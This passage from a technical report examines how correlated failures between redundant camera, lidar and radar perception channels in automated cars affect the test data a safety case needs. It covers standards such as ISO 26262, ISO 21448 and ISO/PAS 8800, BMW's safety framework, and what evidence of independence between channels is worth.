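If ρ is 0.01 and p is 1.3 in 100,000, c is nearly 800. If ρ stays the same while the subsystems improve, c grows, so a c measured on today's networks can't be used for better ones. To reach one error in a billion with a ρ of 0.01 for every pair, the bound would require each subsystem to err only once in 60 million examples instead of once in about 77,000.

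### How much testing does redundancy save?

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how correlation affects the amount of test data needed. In Germany in 2019, people drove at least 250 million kilometres for each road death. In their best case, a car's perception system may cause at most a twentieth as many deaths per kilometre, or one per 5 billion kilometres. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 15 billion kilometres without a fatal failure. At one labelled picture every 10 metres, that is 1.5 trillion pictures, which would cost about €1.2 trillion to label, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

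If a system fails only when two independent channels both fail, each channel needs a failure rate equal to the square root of the target, or one failure in about 71,000 kilometres. This is far easier to test. The table shows the totals when each channel has its own test set. The last row applies the same method to the correlation of 0.40 found between a camera network and a lidar network.

| Test | Failure rate to prove for each channel | Labelled pictures | Saving |
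|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system directly | – | 1.5 trillion | – |
| Two channels, independent | 1 in 71,000 km | 52 million | 28,700 times |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 1 in 50 million km | 37 billion | 41 times |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.40 | 1 in 2 billion km | 1.5 trillion | none |

Gottschalk and colleagues describe the saving at a ρ of 0.01 as a factor of about 100. It drops to 41 because each of the two tests needs its own set of pictures and a stricter confidence level. Testing both channels on the same labelled scenes doubles the savings in the table. Counting failures per picture instead of per kilometre would make the saving for independent channels ten times larger but would not change the last two rows.

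A developer who wants the large saving has to show that ρ is about as small as the failure rate of one channel, here 0.000014. Showing this takes about 13.5 billion kilometres even if ρ is zero. That is nearly as much as the direct test takes, because the only way to estimate ρ is to count joint failures, which the direct test also does.

The estimate may be too low, because it relies on an approximation that works poorly for rare events. For channels that each fail on 1 input in 10,000, the estimate is about 270 million inputs. In that many inputs, independent channels would fail together 2.7 times on average, and channels with a ρ of 0.0001 would do so 5.4 times. The developer could rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence only if the channels failed together at most once, and independent channels would meet that condition only about a quarter of the time.

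Running both channels on unlabelled recordings and checking only the cases where they disagree reduces the labelling needed and finds errors that only one channel makes. But it can miss shared errors, because if both channels miss the same pedestrian, they agree that the road is clear and nobody checks the recording.

Testing the channels separately also can't show how often they fail together, because a joint failure can be recorded only when both observe the same scene. In 2020, Mobileye was running one fleet of development cars with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Such fleets can show only how often each channel fails.

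*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's safety framework for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, contains a smaller example. A camera, a lidar and a radar vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. To allow for the small sample, the framework estimates the miss probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. A direct test would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so assuming independence reduces the number of encounters needed by a factor of 100.

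With a ρ of 0.01 for each pair of sensors, the vote would fail about three to six times as often, depending on how many failures all three have in common. One sensor never failed in the 1,000 encounters, so they contain no information about how its failures overlap with the others'. BMW's framework assumes independence only "in this first analysis" and later models some of the shared causes.

### Different sensors fail for different reasons

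Mud on a lens blocks a camera's view but does not affect a radar, and a metal plate on the road may cause errors in a radar but not in a camera. A second kind of sensor is valuable in such cases even if the channels are not independent, because the car can continue using the working channel.

However, hidden and distant objects are hard for both cameras and lidars to detect, and the two networks tested on nuScenes missed the same objects 1.46 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

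The c of 1.46 on nuScenes does little to defend the 2017 argument. The camera network missed 54% of the objects, so c could not have been above 1.9 even with complete overlap. For a channel that fails once in 100,000 times, c can be as high as 100,000, and the low value on nuScenes is almost no evidence about c at that failure rate.

### Only dangerous errors count

Most errors in a benchmark would not cause a crash. Weast asks whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object correctly in 59 of 60 frames, and argues that missing something 50 metres off the road is irrelevant. Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. This is a sensible way to define a channel's failure rate, p, and it makes p much smaller than the miss rates on nuScenes.

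Whether it also makes ρ smaller depends on which errors drop out. Suppose that each channel errs in 1,010 of a million encounters. A thousand of these are random flickers that last one frame, and ten last long enough to cause a crash. The channels share four of the ten lasting errors. If we count every error, the channels err together about five times, four times from a shared cause and once by coincidence, and ρ is about 0.004. If we count only the lasting errors, ρ is 0.4. The car is equally safe whichever errors we count, but a developer who measured ρ on all errors and applied it to the lasting ones would underestimate how often they occur together by a factor of 100.

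ρ may well fall, however, if a developer excludes distant objects because they pose no immediate danger. On nuScenes, the correlation between the camera and lidar networks was 0.40 overall but only 0.16 for objects within 10 metres, which matter most for an emergency stop. Even at 0.16, the product rule greatly underestimates how often both channels fail together when each fails once in 10,000 times.

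A strict definition of failure also makes ρ harder to measure because it leaves fewer failures to count. Benchmarks probably contain few errors that would inevitably have caused a crash.

### Can benchmark correlations be extrapolated?

Most measurements of ρ for perception networks come from tests in which the networks were wrong on roughly 10% to 50% of inputs. A car's channels should fail far less often, and their remaining errors may be of a different kind. The ρ of 0.40 from nuScenes may therefore not apply to a channel that fails one time in 10,000.

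It weakens a claim of independence just as much, because if a high ρ doesn't carry over to rare failures, a low one wouldn't either. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how much uncertainty remains. Suppose only a certain share of inputs can cause failures, these inputs are equally hard for both channels, and the channels err independently on each of them. In every row of the table, each channel fails on 1 input in 10,000 overall.

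| Share of inputs that can cause failures | Chance that a channel fails on such an input | Both fail | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.02% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that one channel fails on an input where the other has failed. The product rule holds only if the lidar is still right its usual 9,999 times out of 10,000 on inputs where the camera fails. This is possible if the camera's failures come only from causes that don't affect the lidar, such as mud on the camera lens. If even 1% of them come from causes that always make the lidar fail too, ρ is about 0.01.

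The available evidence from lower error rates doesn't suggest that correlation disappears. Networks that misread fewer than 1% of handwritten digits still shared at least two-thirds of their errors, although they differed only in randomness during training. The two programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment that shared 323 failures each failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs, yet their ρ was 0.59, the highest possible for their failure rates. This was one of the more extreme pairs, and programs are not neural networks, but it shows that very rare failures can be strongly correlated.

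Nobody can therefore infer from benchmarks what ρ is for two good channels in a car. This matters more for a developer who relies on the product rule than for one who doesn't. The product rule requires ρ to be close to zero, whereas a developer can test the whole system directly without knowing ρ.

### What safety guidance asks for

In practical guidance published by the University of York's assurance programme, Bloomfield and colleagues ask for experimental data on failure correlation. They also recommend diversity in sensors, manufacturers, software tools, network architectures and training data, and a testing team independent of the development team. These measures are ways to reduce correlation, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not treat them as proof that it is zero.

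It also describes an experimental golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and a lidar. Two channels can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, so the cart relied more on the lidar and used the camera as a check. Bloomfield and colleagues note that assessing such an arrangement would require a detailed analysis of how the two channels' failures are correlated.

Part 9 of ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics and software, covers dependent failures. A developer who splits a demanding safety requirement between two elements has to show that the elements are sufficiently independent. This involves looking for causes that could disable both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, and for ways the failure of one could cause the other to fail.

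That analysis is necessary, but it was designed for faults, and two networks can miss the same pedestrian while all the hardware and software works as intended. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO 26262 for expecting developers to resolve every error they identify, which is unrealistic for a perception system that will always have some errors. Another standard, ISO 21448, addresses such performance limits. It suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for its components, but according to the framework it is vague about how.

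ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in road vehicles, doesn't fill this gap either. According to the framework, it assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk into a performance target for the AI component. For redundant channels, independence matters most in that step. If the two channels together may fail once in 100 million times, each may fail once in 10,000 times if they are independent, but only about once in a million if ρ is 0.01. At that correlation, two channels that each meet the once-in-10,000 target would fail together about 100 times too often.

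The usual tools can also hide the assumption of independence. A fault tree, a diagram of how individual causes combine into a system failure, normally treats those causes as independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* gives an example, with invented but realistic numbers, in which hidden objects impair one sensor and dense traffic impairs the other. But dense traffic also hides objects, so it can impair both sensors. When the model included such links, hidden objects had about 30% more influence on the system's failure rate than in the fault tree.

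BMW's framework similarly identifies conditions that affect several parts of the car at once. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. Even a condition with a weak effect belongs in the model if it affects more than one redundant channel. To find such conditions, BMW's engineers vary several conditions at once on a test track. In a simulated example, 100 runs that changed one condition at a time did not reveal that the angle of an obstacle matters, but 96 runs with every combination of four conditions did.

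Testing under difficult conditions can also reduce the amount of data needed. In the second row of the table above, all failures come from 1% of the inputs. If a developer knew which ones and tested only those, they would need about 30,000 inputs without a joint failure, instead of 3 million ordinary inputs, to support a rate of one in a million. But this only works if the developer has found every condition that can make both channels fail and knows how common each one is.

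### Which differences could count as evidence?

A difference between two channels can support a safety argument if it removes a specific cause of joint failure. Changing the seed or switching to a similar architecture left the overlap in errors almost unchanged, so neither removes any of the causes discussed here. Training data from a separate source can remove gaps and wrong labels that both networks would otherwise learn from. Random halves of one dataset are much weaker evidence of independence, because they have the same gaps. A different sensor has the strongest claim to independence of the differences measured, because it removes causes such as a dirty lens, but the camera and lidar networks on nuScenes still learned from the same scenes and labels.

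A channel without a neural network is more independent in one respect, because it can't inherit mistakes from training data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines an AI path, which has its own voting mechanism, with a simpler path that uses only conventional algorithms, and describes the two as independent. But if the conventional path relies on the same sensors as the AI path, it still can't detect what those sensors don't register, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that conventional programs can share errors too.

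None of these differences justifies a particular value of ρ, so a developer who wants to use ρ in a calculation has to measure it on the actual channels. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining can introduce new errors even if a network improves on average, so a ρ measured before a software update may no longer be accurate afterwards.
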